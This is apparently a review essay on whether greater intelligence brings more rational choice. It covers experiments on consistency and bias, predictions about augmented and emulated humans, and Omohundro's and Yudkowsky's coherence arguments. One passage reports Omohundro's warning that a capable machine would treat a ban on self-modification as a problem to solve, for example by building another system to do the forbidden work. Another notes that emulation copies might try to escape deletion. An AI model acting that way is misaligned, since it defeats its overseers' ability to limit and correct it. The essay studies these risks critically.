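The economist Sydney Afriat devised an index of how serious such contradictions are. It measures how far one would have to shrink the shopper's budgets, when working out what she rejected, for the contradiction to disappear. If one counts only baskets that cost less than 8 as ones she could have bought instead, neither purchase shows a preference between the two baskets, so her index is 8/10, or 0.8. Someone whose choices never contradict each other scores 1.

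The missing 0.2 also represents wasted money, because on at least one of the two days the shopper spent 2 out of 10 for nothing. If she likes Tuesday's basket at least as much as Monday's, she could have bought it on Monday for 8 and been just as happy. If she likes Monday's basket more, she could have bought it on Tuesday for 8 and been happier.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, applied this kind of test to 1,182 participants from a panel of Dutch households. Each made 25 decisions about how to divide tokens between a red and a blue account, knowing that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely. The computer varied the exchange rate at random between decisions. In one round, giving up a red token might gain two blue ones. The 25 decisions form 300 pairs that might contradict each other, as well as longer chains, so it is hard to score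 well by accident.

Consistency varied a lot, both within social groups and between them. Choi and colleagues found that people with higher incomes and more education were more consistent, as were men and younger people. After controlling for current income, education and family structure, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in consistency went with 15–19% more household wealth. The result changed little when they also controlled for past income, risk tolerance and personality test results.

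These results fit the idea that more able people are closer to ideal agents, but education and income are only rough measures of ability. Wealth might also improve consistency by giving people more practice at dividing up money. The age results count against the simplest version of this explanation, because older people have had the most practice and yet were less consistent. But they may also have had less schooling, and a study at one point in time can't easily separate ageing from differences between generations.

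The test also sets a low standard. Someone who put every token in the red account would never contradict herself, even if blue tokens were far cheaper, because her choices would maximise a utility function, the number of red tokens. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so this is a foolish way to invest, and an agent that maximised the expected utility of its winnings would never do it. A high score therefore shows that a person's choices are consistent with one another, but not that they meet the stricter requirements of expected utility.

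### What intelligence predicted about truck drivers

In *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009) tested 1,066 trainee truck drivers at a large American company. The trainees took a non-verbal IQ test and a numeracy test, and played a planning game called Hit 15 against a computer. The players start from a number below 15 and take turns adding 1, 2 or 3, and whoever reaches 15 wins. A good player reasons backwards from 15. Whoever reaches 11 can win on their next turn, because the opponent must leave a total of 12, 13 or 14. By the same reasoning, a player who reaches 7 or 3 can also force a win.

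The trainees also chose between a lottery, such as an even chance of $10 or $2, and a fixed payment that increased with each choice. A cautious person may take the fixed payment from the start, while a bolder one may choose the lottery until the payment is higher. But anyone who takes the fixed payment at $5 should also take it at $6, so switching back to the lottery is inconsistent. The same logic applies to another series, in which the trainees chose between $80 later and a smaller sum sooner. The researchers paid out on some of the choices, so mistakes could lose the trainees money.

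Trainee drivers in the top quarter for IQ were about 25% more likely than those in the bottom quarter to make consistent choices about risk, and about 15% more likely to make consistent choices about time. These differences remained when Burks and colleagues controlled for age, race, schooling, income and personality. The correlations between IQ and consistency were 0.22 and 0.21, so many drivers were more or less consistent than their IQ would suggest.

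Intelligence also predicted what the trainees preferred. When a lottery offered only gains, those with higher IQs were more willing to take it if its average payoff was higher than the fixed payment. When a loss was possible, they were more willing to accept a small certain loss to avoid a lottery with a larger expected loss. They therefore showed less of the pattern Kahneman and Tversky described, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain but take risks to avoid losses. This is what the scarcity argument predicts for people with more mental resources.

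This is hard to reconcile with Stanovich and West's framing experiments, in which ability made no difference. The most likely reason is the design of the task. Trainees saw the payments rise in regular steps, which made the options' sizes easy to compare, whereas people in a between-subjects framing experiment see only one wording and have nothing to compare it with.

An ideal agent may dislike risk, but it should care very little about it when only a few dollars are at stake, because a few dollars hardly change how much it values the next one. The trainees in the bottom third for IQ would have given up 7.5% of a lottery's average value to avoid the uncertainty, compared with 2.3% for the top third (about 45 cents and 14 cents for a lottery worth $6 on average). The more intelligent trainees were also more patient, but this is weaker evidence of rationality, because the theory doesn't require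 patience and someone short of money may have good reason to take $60 today rather than wait for more.

Burks and colleagues suggest that people with lower cognitive ability perceive complicated options less precisely and avoid options they perceive vaguely. A sure $6 now is easy to evaluate, while a lottery or a later payment takes more thought. Intelligence had a similar effect on patience whether one payment was immediate or both were in the future. This is evidence against a competing view, that intelligence makes people patient by helping them control impulses, because intelligence should then matter most when one payment is immediate.

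The study also has some bearing on goal coherence, which few experiments on intelligence address. Most trainees had borrowed money from the company to pay for their training, and the company would cancel the debt if they stayed for a year, but more than half left sooner. Trainees in the top quarter for IQ were roughly twice as likely to stay for six months as those in the bottom quarter, and scores in Hit 15 predicted staying even when Burks and colleagues controlled for IQ.

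More intelligent people may have stayed in the job longer because they foresaw more accurately whether they would like it, as Burks and colleagues suggest, rather than because they stick to their goals. About a quarter of those who left had also been dismissed. A person who plans well can look steadfast simply because she rarely commits to things she will regret.

### Biases that ability does not remove

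People tend to think they are less biased than others, which is known as the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich reported in 2012 that this blind spot was no smaller in more able students, and was if anything slightly larger. Ability makes hardly any difference to several of the biases studied, but able students are used to doing better than others on tests and may reasonably expect to be less biased too.

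Myside bias is similar. In one type of experiment, people list arguments about a controversial question and tend to produce more for their own side than for the other. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) reviewed a range of experiments and found that the size of the bias had very little to do with intelligence. A more intelligent person can think of more arguments but won't necessarily look for them on both sides.

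In 2017, Dan Kahan and colleagues made the stronger claim that people with better numerical skills are more biased about politics. They showed about 1,100 American adults the results of a fictitious skin cream trial. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The patients without the cream did better, since 84% of them improved, compared with 75% of those who used it. But at a glance the cream seems to work, because 223 is the largest number.

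More numerate people were better at seeing this. Other participants were given the same numbers, but labeled as evidence on whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. Numerate people then did much better when the correct answer suited their politics than when it did not, and this gap was wider than among less numerate people. Kahan and colleagues argued that people use their skill selectively, accepting the easy answer when they like it and checking the arithmetic when they don't.

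This finding has not held up well. It would be important if true, because it would mean that extra ability can make a mind less accurate on subjects it cares about. Ballarini and Sloman repeated the experiment in 2017 and found political bias, but it was no greater among more numerate people. When participants had to consider competing interpretations of the numbers before answering, the more numerate were more likely to choose the correct one, even if it contradicted their politics. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. Intelligence now seems unlikely to make this bias worse in general, but there is still little evidence that it removes it.

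### Experiments that change people's abilities

When researchers compare people with each other, they can never control for every difference, because those with high scores also differ from the rest in schooling, health and upbringing. A better experiment would alter one person's abilities and see how her choices change.

In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015) had some participants do 60 to 90 minutes of demanding mental work while others watched relaxing videos. Both groups made choices involving uncertain gains and losses before and after. Fatigue made people's preferences and strategies less stable, which supports the idea that some inconsistency comes from a temporary shortage of mental resources.

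Raising ability is harder. The nearest thing to an enhancement experiment on rational choice is *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023), a trial of the stimulants methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil in 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 35. Each participant took all three drugs and a placebo in random order, at least a week apart, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which.

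After taking a capsule, participants solved knapsack problems. They saw 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and had to choose the most valuable set that stayed within a weight limit. The natural shortcut is to keep adding whichever item has the most value per unit of weight. Suppose the limit is 10, and the items are a lamp with weight 6 and value 9, and two books with weight 5 and value 7 each. Someone using the shortcut picks the lamp, which leaves no room for either book, and gets a total of 9 instead of the 14 that the two books are worth together. With 12 items there are 4,096 possible sets, which a computer can check almost instantly but a person cannot. Like the large shopping decisions that Camara studied, knapsack problems have no known fast general solution.

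Bowman and colleagues expected the drugs to improve results by increasing effort. Effort did increase. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones on the placebo. Dextroamphetamine also made people spend more time and move more items in and out of the knapsack, while the increases with modafinil were too small to be statistically reliable. But participants found the best set about half the time, with no significant change on the drugs, and the average value of the sets they chose fell slightly.

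Move quality, measured as the average gain in value per move, fell with all three drugs. The drop was about as large as the drop from making the problems one and a half points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. People's first full knapsacks also had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they searched less systematically.

People who made better than average moves on the placebo tended to make worse than average moves on the drugs, and vice versa. Luck alone would not explain this, since someone who was lucky on the placebo day should fall back towards the average on another day, not below it. The correlations between the quality of a person's moves with and without the drug ranged from −0.21 for dextroamphetamine to −0.55 for modafinil, though these figures are rough because there were only 40 participants.

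In the sampling model of Vul and colleagues, people become more consistent when they think for longer, but here the people who took the drugs worked for longer and became more erratic. The drugs seem to have made them more willing to try without improving their thinking, and may have disrupted how they organised it.

That is a good reason to be careful about the word "enhancement", though we can learn little from the trial about what a real increase in intelligence would do. The trial tested single doses, at the high end of normal medical use, on people with no diagnosed attention problem. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* discusses the evidence on such drugs but draws no general conclusion about whether they work even in the laboratory. In one analysis it cites, methylphenidate had some effect on memory but did not significantly improve attention or the control of thought and action.

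Electrical stimulation of the brain has also produced trade-offs. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh, in which applying weak currents to one brain area helped people learn numerical material but made them worse at using it automatically. Stimulating another area had the opposite effects. If such trade-offs are common, an augmented human might become more rational in one respect and less so in another.

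### The narrow range of human ability

Many of the studies that found no link between bias and intelligence used university students, who differ less in ability than people in general, and this lowers correlations. If ability and rationality have a correlation of 0.40 in a whole population, and both follow a bell curve, the correlation among people in the top half for ability is only about 0.25. A commenter on *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations*, a forum thread about Stanovich and West's work, points out that their participants came from the upper half of those who take the SAT, the American university entrance test. However, a narrow range shrinks a correlation but does not eliminate it, so biases that show no correlation at all among students are probably not closely tied to intelligence in the general population either.

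Even the full range of human ability is small compared with the differences that matter for enhanced minds. A person at the top of the scale may hold a few more things in mind than an average person and reason somewhat faster, but she can't remember a million numbers or quickly compare ten thousand options. Some biases may persist throughout the human range and disappear beyond it, for instance if avoiding them takes more working memory than any human has. But extra intelligence must eventually stop helping on easy problems, since consistency on the truck drivers' lotteries can't rise above 100%, and harder problems may bring new errors. We therefore can't simply extrapolate from these studies to people far above the present range.

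Everyone in these studies also has the same basic kind of evolved brain, with similar appetites and emotions and a similar tendency to judge things by comparison with whatever they have just seen. Suppose anchoring comes from the way human memory retrieves related facts. More and less intelligent people would then show it to about the same degree, as Stanovich and West found, and so might an augmented human whose memory worked in the same way but held more. A mind with a different kind of memory might not show it at all. A near-zero correlation between a bias and intelligence is therefore some evidence that making a human brain more capable would leave the bias in place, but it is not evidence about whether a mind with another design would have the bias.

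## Predictions about augmented and emulated humans, 2004 to 2025

Minds that start out human could become more capable in several ways, and each would affect their rationality differently. Consider a woman who takes the sure 500 in the first of Kahneman and Tversky's problems and gambles in the second. If a surgeon doubled her memory and changed nothing else, she might well keep switching between the safe choice and the gamble. She might edit her own brain to stop judging outcomes as gains or losses. If she were an emulation, employers could leave her unchanged and make more copies of people who don't switch, until people like her became rare.

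Nobody has yet augmented or emulated humans in the ways these predictions describe. The predictions rest on evolutionary biology, economics and thought experiments, so they are much less reliable than measurements of living people.

### Editing an evolved brain

Anyone who wants to edit herself into a more rational agent should first ask why she isn't one already. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turned this into a general rule, the evolutionary heuristic, in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). For any proposed enhancement, they ask why humans have not already evolved to be that way. They accept three sorts of answer:

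- Conditions have changed. The brain uses about a fifth of a resting adult's energy, which mattered a great deal when food was scarce and matters little now.
- We want something that natural selection did not favour. Selection favours traits that leave more descendants, while a person may care more about being happy or reasoning well.
- Evolution could not get there. Diamond teeth might be useful, but no series of small, useful changes leads to them.

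If none of these applies, the enhancement probably has an unnoticed drawback. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) lists similar reasons why engineers might succeed where evolution did not. For example, engineers have metal, wires and practically unlimited electricity, and they can select for intelligence more strongly than nature did.

The heuristic gives mixed results when applied to human irrationality. As in the scarcity argument, if people use crude rules of thumb only because careful thought was once too slow or tiring, a mind that can think carefully with little time or effort could safely drop them. Changeable goals are harder to dismiss as a defect. A person whose ambitions never gave way to hunger, danger or a crying child would have left few descendants, and most of us would not want to be like that either. An edit that only made someone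 more single-minded could therefore do harm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a further difficulty in his 2009 essay *Growing Up is Hard*. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so if a surgeon enlarges the frontal cortex, every other region has to work in conditions it did not evolve for. Yudkowsky cited the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who suggested that some symptoms of Williams syndrome come from a frontal cortex that is too large relative to the rest of the brain. People with this genetic condition are often talkative and unusually friendly to strangers, but have serious difficulties in other areas. Deacon's explanation is only a hypothesis, but it illustrates how enlarging a useful part of the brain could change the balance of a person's abilities without improving the mind overall.

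The risk grows with the number of edits. If each edit has an independent 5% chance of doing unnoticed damage, a person who makes twenty has only a 36% chance of avoiding such damage. Yudkowsky was especially worried about damage to goals. If someone's emotional balance shifted slightly with each edit, she might not notice, because she would be judging the result by her new feelings. An ideal rational agent would normally avoid such changes, since a future self with other goals would do less to achieve its present ones, but a human editing herself could drift into them by accident.

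Enhancing an emulation is safer than enhancing a living person, because its operators can edit a copy and let the unedited original judge the result. They can also speed up the whole brain without upsetting the balance between its parts, although speed alone would not change its habits.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that values are more likely to drift in emulations than in augmented living brains, because of how engineers would build them. Structures beneath the cortex strongly influence what people want, and their cells are more varied than those of the cortex, so they are harder to model accurately. Engineers would copy what they could and fill in the rest by trial and error. The resulting mind might reason like the original but want different things, without necessarily being less coherent.

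We can also infer less from a mind's human origin with each change to that mind. Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, imagines someone who adds an internet connection to her retina and extra circuits to her working memory, then keeps upgrading for centuries. By 2600 she differs from an artificial superintelligence only in her origin. Schneider asks whether she would still be the same person. On one theory she would be if her memories and overall psychological pattern survived, and on another she would have to keep the same physical material. But how much of her old pattern remains matters more for predicting her choices than whether she counts as the same person.

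### Modestly more intelligent people

A smaller change should preserve much more of the original mind. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that modestly augmented people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as we do. But people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann might begin to understand their own flaws and correct for them. They might notice when they were rationalising, and stop being systematically overconfident or underconfident, even in difficult new fields. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that such people could work out how to build AI safely.

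A scientist who gives each of a hundred ideas an 80% chance of working is overconfident if only 50 work. If about 80 work, she is well calibrated, although she was still wrong about 20 of them. The supplement describes well-calibrated people, who make plenty of mistakes without systematically misjudging their chances. Elsewhere it describes people who succeed whenever they expect to, which is a much higher standard unless they expect success only when they are almost certain of it.

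The two predictions are compatible. Weather forecasters with ordinary brains are often well calibrated about rain, because they make the same kind of forecast every day and soon find out whether they were right. Yudkowsky and Soares need people who are well calibrated about problems that nobody has solved before, where feedback may come too late. That ability would have to come from greater intelligence, or at least accompany it.

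The evidence on living people gives little support for this. More able people are no better at avoiding myside bias, and able students have at least as large a bias blind spot as others. The supplement notes that alchemists reliably fooled themselves, and Isaac Newton was an alchemist. It praises Einstein for working out general relativity from very little evidence, but he also spent much of his last thirty years on a unified field theory that failed. Despite his extraordinary ability in physics, he did not reliably recognize when he was on the wrong track.

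In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, Benson-Tilsen suggests that more intelligent people would find it harder to explain dangers away because they would understand more of them. He concedes that very smart people can deceive themselves, but argues that self-deception has limits. People easily ignore a danger that is abstract or twenty years away, but hardly anyone jumps off a roof believing they can fly. Understanding can make an abstract danger feel concrete. If someone approaches you with a needle that has just been in an HIV-positive person, you recoil even though you can't see the virus, because you know how it spreads.

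This seems right about dangers whose causes a person already understands. It helps a researcher less when she wonders whether her own new theory is true, because a false theory can also feel concrete and well understood.

Benson-Tilsen supports amplification, but in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) he lists every reason he can think of why it might increase the danger from AI, including some he doesn't believe. Several concern rationality. Researchers can raise only what they can measure, which in practice means IQ, so they may produce people who are more capable but no wiser. He compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. Augmented people might also become overconfident because they were cleverer than everyone else, and stop listening to anyone who could correct them. The first people to choose augmentation might already be less humble than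 average.

He also worries that augmented people would form a close community and make the same mistakes. Suppose five advisers are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right 94% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, and their agreement will make them look more reliable than they are.

Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that these risks are guesses, but they fit what we know about intelligence and bias at least as well as the hope that augmented people would correct themselves. Augmented people might still do so if following an argument while monitoring one's motives for making it takes more working memory than any living person has, but nobody has shown that it does. A cautious plan would raise people's intelligence, train their judgement separately, and test their calibration before trusting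 them with anything important.

The prediction that augmented people would stay human also depends on how far the augmentation goes and how it is done. In his 2024 overview, Benson-Tilsen aims for people seven standard deviations above average, or about one in a trillion. Only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so there has probably never been such a person to study. He would combine genetic variants that already occur in living people and are associated with higher IQ. This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry of 2009, because each variant has already worked in many ordinary brains, but nobody has ever had so many of them at once. Yudkowsky and Soares want augmentation to be slow and the people chosen for it to be visibly altruistic from the start, so they are not relying on a human brain alone to guarantee good motives.

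### What competition would select

Once people can copy minds, the kind of mind that becomes common may depend less on what anyone wants than on which minds get copied most. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes two ways this could go badly. In one, uploaded people find it cheaper to buy arithmetic, and later other mental skills, than to maintain their own, until the economy consists of specialised modules that are not whole minds and may not even be conscious. In the other, minds stay recognisably human, but those who spend time on art, friendship, jokes or love lose out to those who only work, until nobody who enjoys such things is left.

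Bostrom claims only that these outcomes are possible. Bayesian Investor (2017), in a reply to such fears, remarks that Bostrom is cautious enough that it is hard to disagree with him. Bostrom concludes that preventing these outcomes might require a singleton, a single body with enough control over the world to decide what competition rewards.

A small advantage can be decisive if it lasts. Suppose 1% of minds are of a more productive type, and their numbers relative to everyone else's grow by 1% a week. They would make up 99% of the population after about eighteen years. At 10% a week, this would take less than two years.

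Such selection would not necessarily favour ideal rational agents. It would remove minds whose inconsistencies lost them resources, either because others exploited the inconsistencies or because the mistakes were wasteful in themselves. Harmless inconsistencies could survive indefinitely. Selection can also favour things that hardly think, such as bacteria. In Bostrom's first scenario, the economy might produce goods very efficiently even though none of its modules had goals or beliefs of its own.

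In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tried to work out in detail what competition would do to emulations, which he calls ems. Hanson's ems have the same mental habits and style as the people whose brains they came from. He assumes that brains will still be too poorly understood for anyone to redesign them, apart from a limited set of useful tweaks, so people change the em population mainly by choosing whom to copy. All the copies of one person form a clan, and most wages go to the thousand most productive clans. Their members are about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

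Hanson predicts that emulated humans will work perhaps twelve hours a day. Most will be at least fifty in subjective age, because he expects productivity to peak late. He predicts that they will tend to be smart, conscientious, calm, agreeable, religious, married and at their best in the morning, and that they will flatter their bosses more and criticise them less. Some of these traits might help a person pursue a stable goal. Others have little to do with accurate beliefs or coherent preferences, and flattery may well make the boss's beliefs less accurate.

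A rough calculation shows that selecting people for productivity selects only indirectly for consistent choice. If productivity followed a bell curve, the thousand most productive of 8 billion people would average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose productivity has a correlation of 0.3 with consistent choice, similar to the correlations between intelligence and tests of rational thinking. The same thousand people would then average only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean for consistency, which is higher than about 95% of people but well within the human range.

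Hanson's ems would, however, have better information about themselves. By watching older copies in the same job, an em could learn how its own career was likely to go, whereas the trainee truck drivers had to predict whether they would like the work. Hanson also expects ems to use better institutions, such as markets in which people bet on the results of possible decisions. Ems might then forecast and choose much better collectively than individually.

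An economist writing for Econlib (2016) objected that Hanson's analysis tacitly treats ems as "just as human as you or me". The main complaint is that Hanson spends only about 2% of the book on the biological humans living at the same time. Hanson's assumption about tweaks matters more for predicting behaviour. He expects the em era to last only a year or two, but a typical em would run at a thousand times human speed, so em researchers would have a thousand or more subjective years to learn to edit minds. If they succeeded, selection could act on minds that no human ever had, and the em population would not stay within the human range for long.

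### How copies could act as one agent

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that the winners of competition among emulations would probably be superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared them to social insects.

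People work much better at some times than at others. An operator could save an emulation's state at regular intervals and find the one from when it worked best, perhaps an hour after breakfast. For each short job, the operator would start a fresh copy from that state and delete it when the job was done. Suppose the original does 10 units of work in her best hour but averages 3 an hour over the whole day, including sleep. Fresh copies from her best hour would do 10 units every hour on the same hardware. Shulman thought this procedure might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour. Hanson later estimated that similar short-lived copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three.

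This works smoothly only if the copies accept deletion. Copies that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape, while members of a superorganism would cooperate.

The operator could improve the emulation in the same way, by giving thousands or millions of copies different training, keeping those that did best and deleting the rest. Engineers could also alter the copies' software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would probably damage the copy, but an operator willing to delete the damaged copies could keep the few alterations that helped. This removes much of the danger Yudkowsky saw in editing a brain, at least for the operator, because each harmful alteration damages only the copy that received it.

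Selection could then produce trustworthy motives as well as skills. Testers would put copies through staged situations to learn whom they were loyal to, and every later copy from the same saved state would start with the same loyalties. Experience would normally make the copies diverge, so each would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before its values had changed much, and replaced with a fresh copy.

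Shulman gives several reasons why people might agree to this. A soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her commitments. Others might not regard deletion as death, since a nearly identical copy would continue. In a 2009 survey that he cites, over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would have reason to edit them. An emulation that cares equally about two of its copies will usually get more of what it wants if each copy also cares about the other as much as about itself.

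Competition then lets superorganisms displace ordinary emulations. If anyone can copy a skilled worker, employers will make more copies until each copy's wage barely covers the rent on the computer that runs it. Suppose that rent is 100 a day and an ordinary emulation earns 100. A superorganism's copy earns 130 on the same computer, so the group can bid the rent up to 120. Ordinary emulations can no longer pay the rent, and the superorganism expands onto their hardware.

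A group like this could resemble a rational agent much more closely than its members do. Each copy would still have human moods and appetites and would change its mind if it lived long enough, but the group's goals would be highly coherent because no copy would live that long. Shulman gives the example of a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own population. For people who care about their own survival, attacking means a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could soon replace the copies it lost, so it could weigh their loss against the spoils as it would any other loss.

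Resetting the copies would also make their choices more consistent, since tired people have less stable preferences and no copy would get tired. But it would not remove a systematic bias. If the original takes the sure 500 and then gambles when facing the loss, a million copies of her will probably do the same, and a vote among them won't correct the bias.

But the group could discover such a bias by starting two copies from the same saved state, telling one that a treatment has a 90% survival rate and the other that it has a 10% mortality rate, and comparing their answers. If everything else is the same, any difference comes from the wording. A living person can't run this test on herself, because she can't forget the first wording before she reads the second. A superorganism could test its members for every known framing effect and write rules to correct the ones it found, although each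 copy would remain as susceptible as before.

Hanson doubted that such groups would grow very large. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he noted that values are more closely integrated within one brain than across a species, and within a team or firm than across a nation, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Shared values also don't guarantee good coordination, since two officers who want the same victory can still misunderstand each other's plans. Hanson also thought that ordinary contracts could provide much of the efficiency Shulman attributed to these groups. An em could agree before its creation to stop running when it could no longer pay, without any devotion to a group.

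His best objection is that copies doing different jobs acquire different skills, which may be hard to merge into one mind. Letting the copies specialise also allows their values to diverge, but resetting them all to the same state would erase their skills. Shulman partly allows for this, since an operator can save a new state after a copy has learned a job. That may be enough for routine work, but a scientist who needs ten years to master a problem would have to keep most of the changes those years made to her mind, including any change in her views about what was worth doing.

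## The argument that self-improving minds become rational agents, 2007 to 2017

Competition removes an inconsistency only if the inconsistency puts a mind at a disadvantage. A mind that could read and rewrite its own program might also remove inconsistencies that no rival had ever exploited. This idea led to the coherence argument, which holds that capable agents will maximise expected utility because any other agent can be made to lose what it values. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro began presenting the argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later gave versions that depend less on self-modification.

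### How a mind could repair itself

In the *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours every day for a month. If shiny bumpers had been common while the species evolved, birds that ignored them would have left more offspring. But natural selection acts only on situations that occur. Omohundro thinks this is why people behave irrationally mainly in situations that were rare during human evolution.

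The *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) defines a self-improving system as one that has a model of its own program and hardware, can reason about possible changes to itself, and can alter any part of itself to perform better. No such system existed at the time. One could, if built, search its own program for situations in which it would waste effort, and correct the fault before any of them arose.

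Omohundro calls these faults vulnerabilities, meaning that they use up space, time, matter or energy without giving the system anything it values in return. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had started from axioms, but Omohundro thought it was hard to argue that a machine with a complicated history would obey any particular set of axioms. It is easier to argue that breaking them wastes resources. A system that is trying to achieve something has reason to avoid waste, whether or not it knows any decision theory.

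In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

- The system has goals that concern results in the world, and limited resources for achieving them.
- If its choices do not fit any utility function, there are situations in which it will waste some of those resources by its own standards.
- It can find these situations by examining itself.
- It can repair the faults without damaging its goals, and for less than the waste would cost it.

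If all four are true, the system has reason to keep repairing itself until the remaining faults are not worth fixing. Its choices should then be close to those of an agent that maximises expected utility. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) calls this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro says that a system will have an incentive to remove all its irrationalities if this does not take too many resources. Suppose a fault appears in one decision out of a thousand, wastes 3 units of a resource each time, and would take 5,000 units to repair. A person who makes 10,000 such decisions in her life will lose 30 units, so she should ignore the fault. A machine that makes 10 million will lose 30,000, so it should make the repair. Minds that are fast, long-lived or copied many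 times make more decisions, so they have reason to correct faults that an ordinary person can sensibly live with.

The premise about self-examination is much more plausible for an artificial system than for an augmented human, who can't inspect her own neurons or easily rewire them. It is a strong assumption even for software, because a system might be able to read every line of its program without understanding what the program would do in a new situation.

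Omohundro expected that forbidding a machine to alter itself would fail if the machine was intelligent enough and self-modification served its goals. It would treat a barrier around its program as a problem to solve. If its designers made it averse to changing its own code, it might build another system to do the forbidden calculations. This is reasonable as a warning about a machine that already aims to improve itself and can act widely in the world. It is less convincing as a claim about every capable machine, because one with narrower goals or fewer opportunities might never try to alter itself.

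### Mistakes that people could not predict

In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the reference website Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that any strong and general process of improvement will tend to remove obvious waste. His version of the argument does not require the mind to understand itself completely or to make the repairs itself. If an AI keeps paying for taxi rides in a circle, its programmers may fix it. A training process that rewards good results will also discourage the habit, as will natural selection if the waste reduces the number of offspring. The AI itself may notice that it is $150 poorer without knowing that its preferences break an axiom.

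He does not expect any real mind to be perfectly coherent, because that would take too much computation. For example, a mathematician might give a difficult conjecture a 30% chance of being true. An hour later, someone asks her for the chance that both the conjecture and a certain lemma are true. The lemma suggests a way to prove the conjecture, so she answers 60%. Her answers are inconsistent, because the conjecture and the lemma can't be more likely to both be true than the conjecture is on its own. She changed her estimate because she thought of something new, not because she received new evidence from outside. A much more capable mind would do the same with problems that were hard for it.

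His conclusion is therefore about what people could predict. If a human can foresee that a very capable mind will make a particular large mistake, the mind could have foreseen it too, with little effort, and would have had good reason to prevent it. Similarly, a weak chess player watching a strong program can't point to the move where it will go wrong, because the program would probably have detected any error she could see. The program may still make errors that only a stronger one could find.

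Yudkowsky gives several ways this could fail. Some inconsistencies might do no harm, so nothing would remove them. The process that produced the mind might fail to correct a particular kind of fault. For instance, a program that learned only by playing against copies of itself might never meet an opponent that could expose its weakness. The fault would last only if the mind also missed it when improving itself. Engineers might also run a fixed set of algorithms on enormous computers and prevent the system from changing itself or building others. That system could be very capable and still make mistakes that people could predict.

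There might also be a better way to make decisions than probability theory and expected utility, and humans haven't had long to look for one. Yudkowsky therefore advises AI developers not to make safety depend on an advanced agent being coherent.

An overlooked fault seems the most serious of these possibilities. A mind that is better than humans in general may still miss flaws that humans can find, particularly if its abilities are uneven. The argument is strongest for a mind that is better than people at examining minds, including its own.

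### The hospital budget

An incoherent agent can waste resources even without the dishonest trader who appears in stories about circular trades. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky borrows an example from a psychology experiment published in 2000. Robert, a hospital administrator, can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or use the money for other hospital needs. Most participants were angry with Robert for even considering the question.

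Suppose that Robert has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He pays $1,000,000 for the transplant, which saves one life, and turns down two other purchases that would each save one life for $500,000. He could have saved two lives instead of one for the same money.

This works for any two prices. Say that Robert funds a treatment at p dollars per life and rejects another at q dollars per life, where q is lower than p. If he moves X dollars from the first to the second, the change in the number of lives saved is:

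X/q − X/p

This is positive whenever q is lower than p. So if Robert can't save more lives by moving money around, every treatment he funds must cost no more per life saved than any treatment he rejects. Some price per life then separates the two groups, and an observer can describe him as if he had applied that price throughout.

The rule is only approximate when the options are large. If Robert has $4,000,000 left, he can't afford a $5,000,000 programme that saves 15 lives. He may have to choose one that saves 8 lives for $4,000,000, which is more expensive per life but still the best use of the money he has.

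Robert also doesn't need to have a price in mind. If he funds every option below $500,000 per life and none above $600,000, and no option falls in between, a price of $510,000 describes his choices as well as one of $590,000. He might find the idea of a price offensive and rearrange the budget until he can't see how to save more people.

He also doesn't have to value all lives equally. He may care more about children and move money so that he saves two more children and eight fewer old people. But suppose he then gives up one of those children to save two old people, and the other to save three. He now saves the same number of children as he did at the start, and three fewer old people. However he weighs the old against the young, the original budget was better.

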